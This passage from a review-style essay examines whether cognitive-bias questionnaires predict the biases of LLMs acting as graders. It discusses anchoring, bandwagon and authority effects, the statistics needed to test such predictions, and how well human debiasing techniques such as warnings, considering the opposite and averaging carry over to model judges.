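Political preferences seem to carry over better. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) gave models political questionnaires and examined their policy recommendations, their sentiment toward public figures, and how closely their language resembled that of Republican or Democratic members of Congress. All four methods indicated that most chatbots lean left, so a questionnaire can pick up a tendency that also appears in free writing.

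But agreement on the overall direction is a weak form of prediction. The models Malberg and colleagues tested averaged 0.39 on anchoring, so someone could correctly predict that a particular model will anchor when grading without looking at that model's score. The score is useful only if it helps identify which models will anchor more when grading.

Researchers can also test whether one bias predicts another. *CogBias* (2026) groups biases into four families by their presumed mechanism. If the biases in a family do share a mechanism, models that score high on one should tend to score high on the others. Bose rejects a single susceptibility score even for one model, because his five experiments on gpt-oss-120B produced four different patterns. He argues that the average of those patterns doesn't correspond to any mechanism.

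### Measuring the bias while the model judges

Researchers can avoid the inference by putting the suspected cause of bias into a grading task. Ye and colleagues had six models choose the better of two answers, then choose again under two conditions. In one, nothing had changed. In the other, the researchers had altered an answer or the instructions, for example by adding a fake citation or a claim that 90% of people preferred one answer. If *y* is the first verdict, *y*<sub>rand</sub> the repeated verdict and *ŷ* the verdict after the alteration, then for a set *D* of answer pairs

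$$\text{robustness} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} \mathbb{I}(y_i = \hat{y}_i) \qquad \text{consistency} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} \mathbb{I}(y_i = y_{\text{rand},i})$$

Here 𝕀 is 1 when the two verdicts match and 0 when they don't. The consistency rate is needed because the models picked their words partly at random, so some verdicts would change anyway. These are the percentages of verdicts that stayed the same:

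| Judge | Nothing changed | Fake citation | Claim about the majority | Answers in a different order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% | 68.8% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 63.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 69.0% | 78.1% |
| Claude-3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 61.0% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2 72B | 90.4% | 77.9% | 71.0% | 76.0% |

Claude-3.5 was the most robust of the six to fake citations and the least robust to claims about the majority. GPT-4-Turbo changed 15.4% of its verdicts after a fake citation, but it also changed 14.4% when nothing was different, so the citation may have had almost no effect. The comparison is rough, because the citation and majority tests used only 150 pairs from a set of 439. The robustness rate also does not distinguish a judge that favoured answers with citations from one that turned against them.

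Even within one grading task, the strength of "authority bias" varies with the kind of citation. Fake web addresses swayed the judges less than fake quotations or book references did. A vignette about a famous professor might therefore predict the effect of one kind of citation but not another.

The results also bear on the third premise, that grading triggers the disposition. Ye and colleagues found stronger biases on answer pairs from preference datasets than on pairs about mathematics and science. They suggest that the preference pairs were closer in quality, which made the judges easier to sway. They tested different biases on the two sets, so the kind of bias could also explain the difference. But when they repeated the comparisons without changing anything, the judges gave the same verdict at least 97% of the time on the mathematics and science pairs and only 86% to 93% of the time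 on the preference pairs, which supports their suggestion. A model could therefore show a strong bias in vignettes but rarely show it when grading answers that clearly differ in quality.

A model's ability to recognize a bias is a poor sign that it will resist it. Ye and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo and Claude-3.5 to look for bias in judging prompts. GPT-4-Turbo identified the majority claim in 100% of cases and Claude-3.5 in 92%, yet the claim swayed these two models more often than any other judge.

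### Published results for the same models

Malberg and colleagues used vignettes and Ye and colleagues used grading tasks, so neither study directly tests whether a model's vignette score predicts how it judges. Their results can be compared loosely where the models overlap. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.80 on the bandwagon effect in the vignettes, far above the average of 0.33. The judge that Ye and colleagues call ChatGPT, probably a version of the same model, kept its verdict more often than GPT-4-Turbo or Claude-3.5 did when told what the majority preferred. In this comparison, a very high vignette score didn't correspond to unusual susceptibility as a judge.

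DeepSeek-R1 had an anchoring index of 0.28 on Huang and colleagues' estimation questions, below the usual human range. When it acted as a judge in Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment, its scores dropped more than those of five of the other seven models. But the index doesn't measure a drop that occurs whether the earlier score was high or low, so a model could do badly on one measure and well on the other without contradiction.

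These two cases are reasons to be cautious about vignette scores, but they can't show that the scores have no predictive value. The studies may have used different versions of a model, and their measures differ. The two models were also chosen because the studies happened to include them, so they are weak evidence about other models.

### How a direct test would work

A direct test would give many models a set of vignettes and a set of grading tasks, keeping each model's version and settings the same for both. Researchers would calculate each model's bias score on the vignettes and on the grading tasks, then check whether models with higher vignette scores also have higher grading scores.

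The psychology test and the judging task have to test the same kind of bias. GPT-4o's choices shifted by 41 points between gain and loss wording in Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios, but it contradicted itself on only 7.6% of items when Hwang and colleagues reversed an evaluation question. These are different kinds of framing, so the difference between the results doesn't show that the psychology test failed to predict how the model judges. For anchoring, a closer match would pair a vignette in which a manager sees a colleague's estimate with a grading task in which the judge sees an earlier mark.

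Researchers should also fix the test material before they see any results, so that they can't select wordings that produce a correlation. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* drew five scenarios for each of six biases from Malberg and colleagues' tests and fixed all 30 before running the experiment. Researchers could do the same with the vignettes in a direct test, although they would probably need more than five per bias to rank models reliably.

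A psychology test score and a judging score must come from separate data to show that one predicts the other. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* reports a correlation of 0.97 across six models between how much a model's diagnostic accuracy fell when a simulated patient suggested a wrong diagnosis, and the share of the model's errors that matched the suggestion. For ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo, accuracy fell by 39 points and 81% of errors matched. Both measures come from the same consultations, so the correlation shows that the errors followed the patients' suggestions, but not that a score on one task predicts behaviour in another.

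### How many models the test needs

If *r* is the correlation between the two scores and *n* the number of models, the usual test of significance calculates

$$t = \frac{r\sqrt{n-2}}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

With eight models, the number of judges in Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment, *t* must exceed 2.45 to be significant at the 5% level. That requires a correlation above about 0.71. The threshold falls as the number of models rises:

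| Number of models | Smallest significant correlation |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.44 |
| 45 | 0.29 |

The formula assumes the models are independent, so a sample with several models from one family needs a stronger correlation to reach significance than the table lists. Even a significant result from eight models would be imprecise. An observed correlation of 0.71 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.94.

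Unreliable scores make a real relationship harder to detect. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation between models that reflects lasting differences between them. Suppose the models' true vignette scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, and each wording moves each model's score by a random amount that also has a standard deviation of 0.10. With *k* wordings, the reliability of the average score is

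$$\text{reliability} = \frac{0.10^2}{0.10^2 + 0.10^2/k}$$

This gives 0.5 for one wording and 0.8 for four. If the errors in the two tests are unrelated, the correlation that researchers can expect to observe is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_{\text{vignette}} \times \text{reliability}_{\text{grading}}}$$

Suppose the true correlation is 0.8 and the grading score has a reliability of 0.8. With one vignette wording, the expected correlation is 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.51. With four wordings, it is 0.64. Both values are below the threshold for eight models and above the one for 20. With one wording, even a perfect true correlation would show up as about 0.63, so a study of eight models would miss it more often than not. A non-significant result from such a study would be almost no evidence against the inference.

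### A correlation that capability could explain

A strong correlation could also mislead, because some models may be steadier than others on every test. Across the six judges tested by Ye and colleagues, robustness to fake citations has a correlation of 0.97 with robustness to a change in the order of the answers, although order has nothing to do with authority. Its correlation with robustness to majority claims is −0.41, even though citations and majority claims are both about other people's opinions. Six judges are too few to settle anything, and the tests drew on the same set of answers, so pairs of similar quality may have made judgments less stable on both the citation and order tests. Still, a vignette about authority might predict the effect of fake citations only because it picks out steadier models.

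To check for this, researchers can include a measure of general capability, such as accuracy on ordinary grading tasks with known answers, and ask whether the vignette score still helps. If *V* is the vignette score, *J* the bias score in judging and *C* capability, the correlation that remains after allowing for capability is

$$r_{VJ \cdot C} = \frac{r_{VJ} - r_{VC}\,r_{JC}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{VC}^2)(1 - r_{JC}^2)}}$$

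Suppose the two bias scores correlate at 0.60, and capability correlates at −0.70 with the vignette score and −0.80 with the judging score. After controlling for capability, the correlation between the two bias scores is only 0.09. If you already knew each model's capability, the vignette score would add almost nothing to your prediction of its judging bias.

Researchers have to make this comparison separately for each bias. Bini and colleagues found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers about preferences but more rational answers about beliefs. Averaging preference and belief biases together could hide these opposite trends.

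### What the psychology tests are still good for

Even if vignette scores predict a judge's behavior poorly, the experiments behind them are a good source of hypotheses about judges. Anchoring experiments can be adapted by adding an earlier mark to the judge's prompt, and Asch's experiments by adding other judges' votes. Explanations of the human effects can lead to more specific tests. For example, the selective accessibility explanation of anchoring leads to a comparison of spelling and logic marks, which an ordinary audit of the judge's accuracy probably wouldn't include.

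Vignettes are also useful before a company has any submissions to grade, because they can indicate which irrelevant details to test first. A low bias score on a vignette isn't a good reason to skip the grading test, since the model may have recognised the vignette, or the answer may have been too obvious for an irrelevant detail to change it. Once real submissions are available, the company can add an earlier mark or a fake citation to some of its grading prompts, count how many decisions change, and compare that with how many change when the original prompts are run again.

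## Whether human debiasing techniques work on model judges

Suppose a company adds an earlier mark to some of its grading prompts and finds that many decisions change. It then needs a remedy, and psychologists have spent decades looking for ways to reduce similar errors in people. Most of their techniques have an obvious equivalent for an LLM judge, but each relies on something that may not be true of a model:

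| Technique for people | Equivalent for an LLM judge | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the biasing information | Delete earlier scores, names and votes from the prompt | Someone knows what to delete |
| Warn the person | Name the bias, or say what to disregard | The ability to monitor one's own judgment |
| Score separate criteria first | Ask for a mark on each criterion, then an overall mark | Marks that don't influence each other |
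| Hold the person accountable | Ask for reasons, or say that someone will check the verdict | Concern for reputation |
| Consider the opposite | Have the judge argue for the other verdict or answer the reversed question | Reasons that hadn't come to mind |
| Train the person | Tune the model on examples of unbiased verdicts | A lesson that transfers to new cases |
| Average independent judgments | Combine several answers or several models | Errors that differ between judges |

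### Withholding the information

Withholding the biasing information has the simplest human evidence, because the control group in an anchoring experiment already tests it. People in that group never see the anchor, so it can't influence them. For the same reason, examiners often mark essays without knowing who wrote them.

Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend removing irrelevant metadata from a judge's prompt wherever the workflow allows. They didn't test this as a separate remedy, but deleting the metadata produces their baseline prompt, so the baseline results show what it would achieve. Removal is possible even after a model has seen an earlier mark, because a new call starts without it, whereas a person can't forget the mark on request.

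If the earlier mark is useful evidence, the company can get the judge's score first and then combine the two marks with a fixed formula. That way, a person decides how much weight the earlier mark gets.

Some causes of bias are harder to remove. A fake citation is part of the answer under review, so deleting it changes what the judge is grading. The wording of the question can't be withheld. Someone also has to know which details to delete, though a model may be able to help. *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2024) mentions an earlier remedy, BiasBuster by Echterhoff and colleagues, in which the model rewrites the prompt itself. Ye and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo always recognised a claim about the majority as a source of bias but still followed it. A model that can spot such a claim could delete it before another call judges the answer. But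 it might also delete something relevant, so a person should compare a sample of the rewritten prompts with the originals.

### Warnings

Warning people about anchoring has generally not worked well. *CogBias* cites a review and a set of experiments in which the effect persisted even when researchers warned participants. To correct for an anchor, people have to know how far it moved their judgment, and they usually don't. In Evans and colleagues' experiments, students also still showed a large belief effect after stricter instructions to judge only whether the conclusion followed.

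Kapetanovic and colleagues tested a warning on GPT-4.1, using one answer to a summarisation task. The warning told the judge to follow only the rubric and disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. They also tested a step-by-step instruction, which told it to assess each criterion separately, with evidence, before giving a final score. For each version they made 100 calls without an earlier score and 400 with one:

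| Added instruction | Average without earlier score | Average with earlier score | Shift | Effect of each extra point in the earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | +0.267 |
| Step by step | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | +0.506 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | −0.007 |

With the warning, it no longer mattered whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, but the presence of a score still lowered the mark by almost half a point. The warning had made the judge more generous without making it more independent. It raised the average from 3.82 to 4.04 when the prompt included an earlier score, back above the pass mark of 4, but it raised the average by about as much when there was no earlier score. Testing only prompts with an earlier score would therefore have made the warning appear to work.

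With the step-by-step instruction, the shift grew because the average score without an earlier score rose, while the average with one barely changed. The results for this instruction and for the warning both come from one model grading one text, and the intervals for the warning and for no instruction overlap, so there is no good evidence that the warning made anchoring worse.

The warning did better on the compliance labels. These are GPT-4.1's numbers of correct verdicts, first without a label and then with a wrong one in the prompt:

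| Added instruction | 219 cases the old classifier got right | 222 cases the old classifier got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 167 → 150 | 48 → 25 |
| Step by step | 149 → 137 | 82 → 50 |
| Warning | 163 → 163 | 66 → 50 |

On the cases the classifier got right, the warning removed the estimated loss of accuracy, although the 95% interval runs from a loss of 5.0 percentage points to a gain of 4.6. On the cases it got wrong, the wrong label still reduced the judge's correct verdicts by 16. Across both groups, wrong labels reduced correct verdicts by 40 with no instruction, 44 with step-by-step reasoning and 16 with the warning. The warning therefore removed more than half of the damage on this task, but it removed none on the summarisation task. The tasks differ in too many ways to say why, and Kapetanovic and colleagues don't recommend either instruction for general use.

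Sumita and colleagues tested a shorter warning on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges. It asked the model to answer "while being aware of" a named bias. For the bandwagon effect, each judge compared the same two answers twice, once after reading that most people preferred the first answer and once after reading that most preferred the second. The score is the share of pairs on which the judge followed the supposed majority both times:

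| Added instruction | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 21.4% |
| Give a reason | 36.8% | 16.5% |
| Be aware of the bias | 26.0% | 14.2% |
| Answer as most people would | 95.5% | 25.5% |

The warning had the largest benefit in both models. But a judge that tossed a coin would follow the majority both times on 25% of pairs, so GPT-3.5's 26.0% could mean that it judged more carefully or more randomly. The experiment measured consistency, not accuracy, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

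The remedy in the last row did not carry over from people to models. In crowdsourcing, researchers ask workers to predict the label that most other workers would choose, which discourages them from relying on their own unusual views. But the judge's prompt had just stated what most people preferred. When asked to answer as most people would, GPT-3.5 could repeat that preference, which was arguably the right answer to the new question.

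Warnings did little to reduce bias from the order of the answers. In Sumita and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 chose by position on 15.2% of pairs without the warning and 15.3% with it. *CogBias* told three newer models more explicitly that the order was random and that they should judge only the content. Accuracy fell slightly, by 1.1%, and independence from position by 0.9%. A company can deal with this bias by running each comparison in both orders.

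### Separate criteria and reasons

Employers who ask every candidate the same questions and score each quality separately generally predict job performance better than those who hold unstructured conversations. Separate scores limit the halo effect, in which one impressive quality raises the marks for all the others. But structured interviews help for several reasons, so their benefit isn't direct evidence about separate scoring alone.

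Kapetanovic and colleagues' step-by-step instruction, which is similar to this technique, nearly doubled the influence of the earlier score's size. One likely reason is that the judge wrote everything in a single reply with the earlier score in its context. If that score lowers the marks for clarity, accuracy and completeness, an overall mark based on all three will be just as low. The judge also reads its previous marks before writing each new one, which could itself create a halo effect.

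A closer equivalent would score each criterion in a separate call, leave the earlier score out of every call, and calculate the overall mark with a fixed formula. Something in the answer itself, such as a fake citation, could still bias every mark upward, and the formula could miss a fatal flaw that an overall reading would catch.

Accountability can also make people more careful, but only under certain conditions. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that it helps most when people know in advance that they will have to justify their decision process to an audience whose views they don't know. When people know the audience's views, they tend to shift their own views toward the audience's.

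A prompt can state that an expert will review the verdict, but the judge has no career or reputation that a bad review could damage. It may still respond to the sentence, because people in its training text write differently when an expert will read their work. But the sentence could also add a bias, since Gupta and colleagues found that judges became more lenient when the prompt mentioned the consequences of low scores.

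Asking a model judge for reasons preserves the part of accountability that doesn't depend on reputation. In Sumita and colleagues' experiment, this reduced the bandwagon score in both models, though by less than the warning did, and slightly increased GPT-3.5's preference for longer answers. Accountability may work better on the people who run the judge. If a company publishes how often irrelevant details change its judge's verdicts, it has a reason to fix or replace a bad judge.

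### Considering the opposite

In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston asked people to consider whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction. This reduced bias more than telling them to be fair and unbiased. The technique is also consistent with the selective accessibility explanation of anchoring, in which an anchor brings to mind facts that fit it. Someone who looks for reasons the anchor might be wrong should recall other facts.

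The equivalent for a model judge is to ask it for the strongest case against its first verdict, then for a final decision. A model will nearly always produce such a case, however weak, because the prompt asks for one. It may then reverse a correct verdict, so researchers need to count both the correct and the incorrect verdicts that this step changes.

Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, built a related procedure for questions about social stereotypes. These are ordinary questions that the model answers, not grading tasks. The same stereotype can appear as "men are more rational than women" or "women are more emotional than men", and models often showed different amounts of bias under the two wordings. In DeFrame, the model

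1. answers the question,
2. rewrites it with the opposite framing,
3. uses both versions to write a short guideline for a fair and consistent answer, and
4. revises its first answer.

The procedure takes four calls per question. Across eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, it reduced the gap between positive and negative framings by 92% on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes.

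Lim and colleagues also added the steps one at a time, which helps show how much of the benefit came from the opposite framing. These are the gaps for Llama 3.1 8B, where zero means equal bias under both framings:

| Steps | Disability | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −12.3 | −3.9 | −6.0 |
| Revision | +2.1 | −5.1 | −1.0 |
| Revision and guideline | +3.4 | −2.8 | +0.8 |
| Revision, guideline and opposite framing | +0.2 | −2.5 | −0.8 |

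Asking the model to revise its answer accounted for most of the reduction in the disability and race gaps, but revision alone widened the gender gap. The opposite framing clearly helped on disability and hardly changed the other two gaps. So "considering the opposite" may be the wrong name for much of what DeFrame does in this model, although the full procedure was the most consistent of the four.

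The questions behind these figures don't contain enough information to choose between the people they mention, so the right answer is "unknown". A model that gave this answer to every question would show no bias and no gap. To find out whether a remedy has made a model too cautious, researchers also have to ask questions where the text identifies the right person.

### Asking both questions and combining the answers

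A grader can apply the idea more mechanically by asking whether an answer is correct and, in a separate call, whether it is incorrect. If *A* is the judge's probability of saying yes to the first question and *B* its probability of saying yes to the second, the combined estimate that the answer is correct is

$$\text{combined} = \frac{A + (1 - B)}{2}$$

Suppose an unbiased judge would give the answer a 60% chance of being correct. A constant lean of 10 percentage points toward "yes" raises both *A* and *B*, while a fake citation that impresses the judge by 15 points raises *A* and lowers *B*:

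| Influence on the judge | *A*: yes to "correct?" | *B*: yes to "incorrect?" | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Lean toward "yes" | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Fake citation | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| Both | 85% | 35% | 75% |

The combination completely cancels the lean toward "yes" but does not reduce the effect of the citation. The last judge's combined verdict is still 15 points too favourable to the answer, though it could look unbiased because it no longer depends on how the company words the question.

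Even the cancellation works only if the lean is constant. If the unbiased estimate is 95%, a 10-point lean can raise *A* only to 100%, while *B* rises from 5% to 15%, so the combined estimate drops to 92.5%. A judge that sometimes misreads "incorrect" as "correct" would also do worse with both questions than with the first alone. So separating the causes of yes-saying, as Haonan Huang did, helps a company decide whether this remedy suits its judge.

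Many judges return a single word instead of a probability. When the two verdicts contradict each other, the company can treat the case as undecided and send it to a person. This would be about 6% of cases at the rate Hwang and colleagues measured for GPT-5.

### Training and lessons in the prompt

People can learn to make fewer of these errors. Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported in 2015 that one session with an instructional video or a computer game reduced several biases, including anchoring, and that some of the improvement lasted at least two months. The equivalent for a model is further tuning on pairs of prompts that differ only in an irrelevant detail and have the same correct verdict. *CogBias* cites work by Wei and colleagues in which synthetic training data reduced models' tendency to agree with users. A model may learn too narrow a lesson, such as ignoring earlier scores only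 when they appear in the training data's format, or one so broad that it ignores evidence it should use.

Putting the lesson in the prompt is easier, but the results have been discouraging. Bini and colleagues tried this with 12 models from 2024 or earlier, using their economic questions rather than judging tasks. Telling the models to think as a rational investor who maximises expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) increased rational answers by 4.3% on questions about preferences and 3.3% on questions about beliefs.

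They then added more detailed help for three of the questions about risk. A four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not improve the answers. A summary of the human errors that Kahneman and Tversky documented, ending with an instruction to avoid them, reduced rational answers by about 29% and increased human-like answers by about 20%.

Bini and colleagues suggest that the extra information overloaded the models. The summary may instead have acted as a cue, since it described the human answers at length and rejected them in one sentence. Similarly, naming a conformity experiment made Bose's model conform. A warning that describes a bias in detail could therefore induce that bias in a judge. To separate the explanations, researchers could replace the summary with an equally long text about something else. If the models still gave fewer rational answers, length would be the likelier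 cause.

### Averaging

Averaging guesses helps when their errors differ. In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people the same factual questions twice and found that the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess. Averaging guesses from two different people helped much more, because their errors overlap less.

Repeated answers from one model are like repeated guesses from one person, so averaging them reduces random error but not a bias they all share. Kapetanovic and colleagues' −0.429 shift, for example, is a difference between averages of 100 and 400 answers, so it remained after averaging.

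Using several models helps only if their biases differ. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' main experiment, the average shift across all eight judges was −0.25, so a panel of them would do better than Claude 4.5 Sonnet or GPT-4.1 alone but worse than either of the two larger Llama models.

Averaging works better when the prompts push the judge in opposite directions. Running a comparison in both orders does this for position bias, and asking a question and its opposite does it for a lean toward "yes". For anchoring, a company could try showing the judge a high earlier score in one run and a low one in another, then averaging the two results. This would cancel the pull toward each number if the pulls were equal, but if the judge deducts half a point after seeing any earlier score, the average would still be half a point too low.

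### Overcorrection and lost accuracy

A debiasing technique can overcorrect and give a judge the opposite bias, which some tests would count as a success. Sumita and colleagues' bandwagon score counts only the pairs on which the judge sided with the majority both times, so a judge that always chose the less popular answer would score zero, the best possible result. Their score for length bias can show overcorrection because it is positive when the judge prefers longer answers and negative when it prefers shorter ones. The warning moved GPT-4's score from +0.031 to −0.011, a slight preference for shorter answers.

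Averages can hide overcorrection as well. Suppose a judge gives an essay 4.2 when it sees no earlier score. With a warning, it gives 4.4 after an earlier score of 2 and 4.0 after an earlier score of 5, because it moves away from the earlier score. Its average is still 4.2, but the anchoring index is (4.0 − 4.4) / (5 − 2), or −0.13. Researchers therefore need anchors both above and below the score the judge gives without one, and should report the results for each side separately.

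Every test also needs prompts that contain the remedy without the biasing detail. With *T* and *C* again standing for the average marks under treatment and control, the effect of a remedy on the bias is

$$(T_{\text{remedy}} - C_{\text{remedy}}) - (T_{\text{none}} - C_{\text{none}})$$

In the summarisation test, the original shift was negative, so a successful remedy would have produced a positive number, but the warning scored −0.03 and the step-by-step instruction −0.20. One result in *CogBias* is hard to interpret because it lacks such a control. On survey questions, a note that the options were in random order seemed to improve independence from position by 40.5%. However, only the prompts with the note shuffled the options, and the shuffling alone could explain much of the gain.

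The same paper tested activation steering, a remedy with no human equivalent that Bertolazzi and colleagues also used against belief bias. The researchers subtract an estimated bias direction from the model's activations while it works:

$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

Here *h* is the model's original activations, *v* is the direction and α is the strength of the correction. Steering reduced bias scores by 26% to 32% in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. But subtracting random directions also reduced them, and the estimated directions did only 1.6% better, so much of the benefit may have come from disturbing the model in any way. Llama lost less than one percentage point on average across 25 tests of general ability, while Qwen lost 10.8 points at the setting that reduced its order bias in pairwise judging.

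Every label that Kapetanovic and colleagues put in the compliance prompts was wrong, so a judge could have become more accurate just by learning to reject any label it saw. The warning doesn't seem to have had this effect, since on the 219 cases the judge chose the wrong label slightly more often when the prompt contained that label than when it didn't. But the experiment can't show whether the warning would also make the judge ignore correct labels that could have fixed its mistakes.

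## What the comparison with human bias allows us to conclude

A remedy that works on people may fail on a model even when both make the same mistake, because the mistake may have different causes. Suppose a judge lowers an essay's mark after seeing an earlier low mark, as people do. Someone could draw four conclusions from the likeness, and each needs its own premises:

| Conclusion | Premises |
|---|---|
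| The model's shift deserves the same name | The name refers to a pattern in the answers. The model's answers show that pattern. |
| The shift has the same cause | A certain process produces the pattern in people. The model's answers show the pattern. No other process is likely to produce it. |
| The shift is an error | A normative standard applies to the task. Under that standard, the earlier mark should make no difference. It made a difference. |
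| The model can stand in for people | The model matched people in earlier studies. Whatever made it match them will also operate in the next study. |

### Whether the shift deserves the same name

A judge whose marks move toward earlier marks fits the definition of anchoring. The main objection to using the term is that psychological terms carry assumptions. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human terms for language models are common and becoming more so. They accept that the assumptions behind these terms are often useful, but argue that they can narrow research, for instance by leading researchers to assume that a model must reason in natural language. Similarly, a researcher who calls a shift "anchoring" may look for half-remembered facts and never check whether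 the model is copying a digit from its prompt.

*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) replies that tests of cognitive bias don't prove that models think like people, but do show whether a model's reasoning holds up against misleading anchors or pressure from a user. On this view, the name of a bias describes a test result. This works well for anchoring and framing effects, which researchers define by the answers alone, but poorly for "obedience" and "acquiescence", which imply a reason for the answer.

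### Whether it has the same cause

Matching people's answers does not show that a model reaches them in the same way. A lookup table could store the average human answer to every question psychologists have published. Asked what percentage of United Nations members are African countries, it would return 25% after an anchor of 10 and 45% after an anchor of 65. It would reproduce every classic result, and so show every bias that is defined only by answers, without doing any reasoning.

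A language model, unlike the table, can answer questions whose answers nobody has stored, but this does not show that it shares the human process. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use this ability as a test of competence in arithmetic. They argue that a model relying on a giant table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, because it couldn't handle new ones. But a program that simply draws a straight line between the table's two entries can also answer new questions. For an anchor of 40 it will return 36%, a believable human estimate, even though it contains no information about Africa.

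Better evidence comes from tests on which the explanations disagree. Bayes' rule shows why:

$$\frac{P(\text{human process} \mid \text{result})}{P(\text{imitation} \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{human process})}{P(\text{imitation})} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{human process})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{imitation})}$$

Suppose a model that uses the human process would show ordinary anchoring 90% of the time, and so would a model that imitates published answers. The ratio of these probabilities is 1, so finding the effect doesn't help us tell which process caused it. Now suppose researchers ask about a monument's height and then its width, as Strack and Mussweiler did. If the anchor's effect has an 80% chance of shrinking under the human process and a 20% chance under imitation, seeing it shrink multiplies the odds of the human process by 4. A 50% probability that the model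 uses the human process then rises to 80%.

However, Strack and Mussweiler's result has also been published, so a model that imitates its training text might reproduce it too. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) treats such imitation as the most important alternative explanation of any human-like result. The model's result would reflect a human process under either of two rival accounts of anchoring, insufficient adjustment and selective accessibility, but not if the model is only producing what its training text predicts.

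The paper proposes asking a second model, from another developer, to predict how a healthy adult would respond to the input given to the tested model and, separately, how a language model would. If the tested model scores as the literature on people predicts, we can't tell from the experiment whether it has the human-like state or is reproducing that literature. A departure from the forecast would be more informative, provided the forecast reflects the literature accurately. Otherwise, the departure may only mean that the forecast was bad.

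Binz and Schulz, who favour studying models with psychology's methods, think experiments protect against being fooled by such similarities. They give the example of a horse called Clever Hans. In 1904, sixteen leading academics declared that the horse could solve mathematical problems, and Oskar Pfungst needed years of investigation to prove that it was reacting to the people watching it.

Binz and Schulz's work with GPT-3 includes a case where one condition alone would have misled them. They described three substances in wine casks and asked how many casks would contain substance C after someone added substance B by hand. When they told GPT-3 that A causes both B and C, it correctly treated the added B as no evidence about C. But it made the same predictions when they told it that B causes A and A causes C, although adding B should then have made C more likely. They conclude that the first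 set of correct answers was probably accidental.

A human-like tendency can also have a cause specific to language models. In a gambling task, GPT-3 strongly favoured whichever option had already appeared more often, even when there was no reason to. People also repeat earlier choices in many situations, though apparently not in this task. Binz and Schulz attribute GPT-3's tendency partly to its training in predicting the next word, since a phrase that has just appeared in a text is likely to appear again.

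### Whether it is an error

Whether the model's answer is wrong depends on the standard and on what "wrong" refers to, not on whether people make the same mistake.

Imagine a judge with perfect logic but no memory of where a number came from. It knows that it has seen a 3.0, but not whether a careful examiner or a random-number generator produced it. The judge's own reading of the essay suggests 4.5. If the 3.0 came from the examiner, the best combined estimate would be 4.2, and if it was random, the best estimate would still be 4.5. If the judge considers the two sources equally likely after taking everything else into account, it should report

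$$0.5 \times 4.2 + 0.5 \times 4.5 = 4.35$$

If the number was in fact random, the judge followed an anchor even though its reasoning was sound. The random number lowered the student's mark by 0.15 points, so the verdict violates the standard of independence.

Millière and Rathkopf distinguish *performance*, how closely a system's behaviour matches a normative standard, from *competence*, its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. The forgetful judge is competent but performs badly because it lacks a piece of information. The lookup table has the opposite problem, since its answers match people's but don't come from any general ability. A bias score measures performance, so it can't by itself show that a model is unable to reason correctly.

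They argue that researchers apply this distinction unevenly. When a model does well, researchers ask whether it really has the ability, but when it does badly, they rarely ask whether something else caused the failure. An earlier study found that people outperformed language models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no examples. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

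This defence could excuse any failure unless researchers test it. If the forgetful judge's mark shifts because information is missing, printing the words "random number" beside the 3.0 should remove the shift. With a language model, researchers can keep that label in the prompt while the model writes the mark. If the mark still moves toward the 3.0, missing information doesn't explain the shift.

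### Whether the model can stand in for people

The lookup table is an excellent substitute for people on the questions it covers, since it returns their average answer every time. So a model can be a useful substitute without reasoning as people do, but it has to match them on whatever the next study measures.

An average is often not enough. Asch's students followed the wrong majority on 36.8% of the 12 trials that tested them. Suppose a program used that figure to simulate students, giving each one an independent 36.8% chance of erring on every trial. The share of simulated students who never erred would be

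$$(1 - 0.368)^{12} \approx 0.4\%$$

About a quarter of the real students made no errors. The program would reproduce the textbook result but be badly wrong about individual students.

Models can also diverge from people on new questions. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made small wording changes that greatly changed the meaning of questions. The models' responses then differed notably from people's, even for CENTAUR, which its developers had tuned on responses from psychology experiments. Schröder and colleagues recommend checking a model against human responses for every new application.

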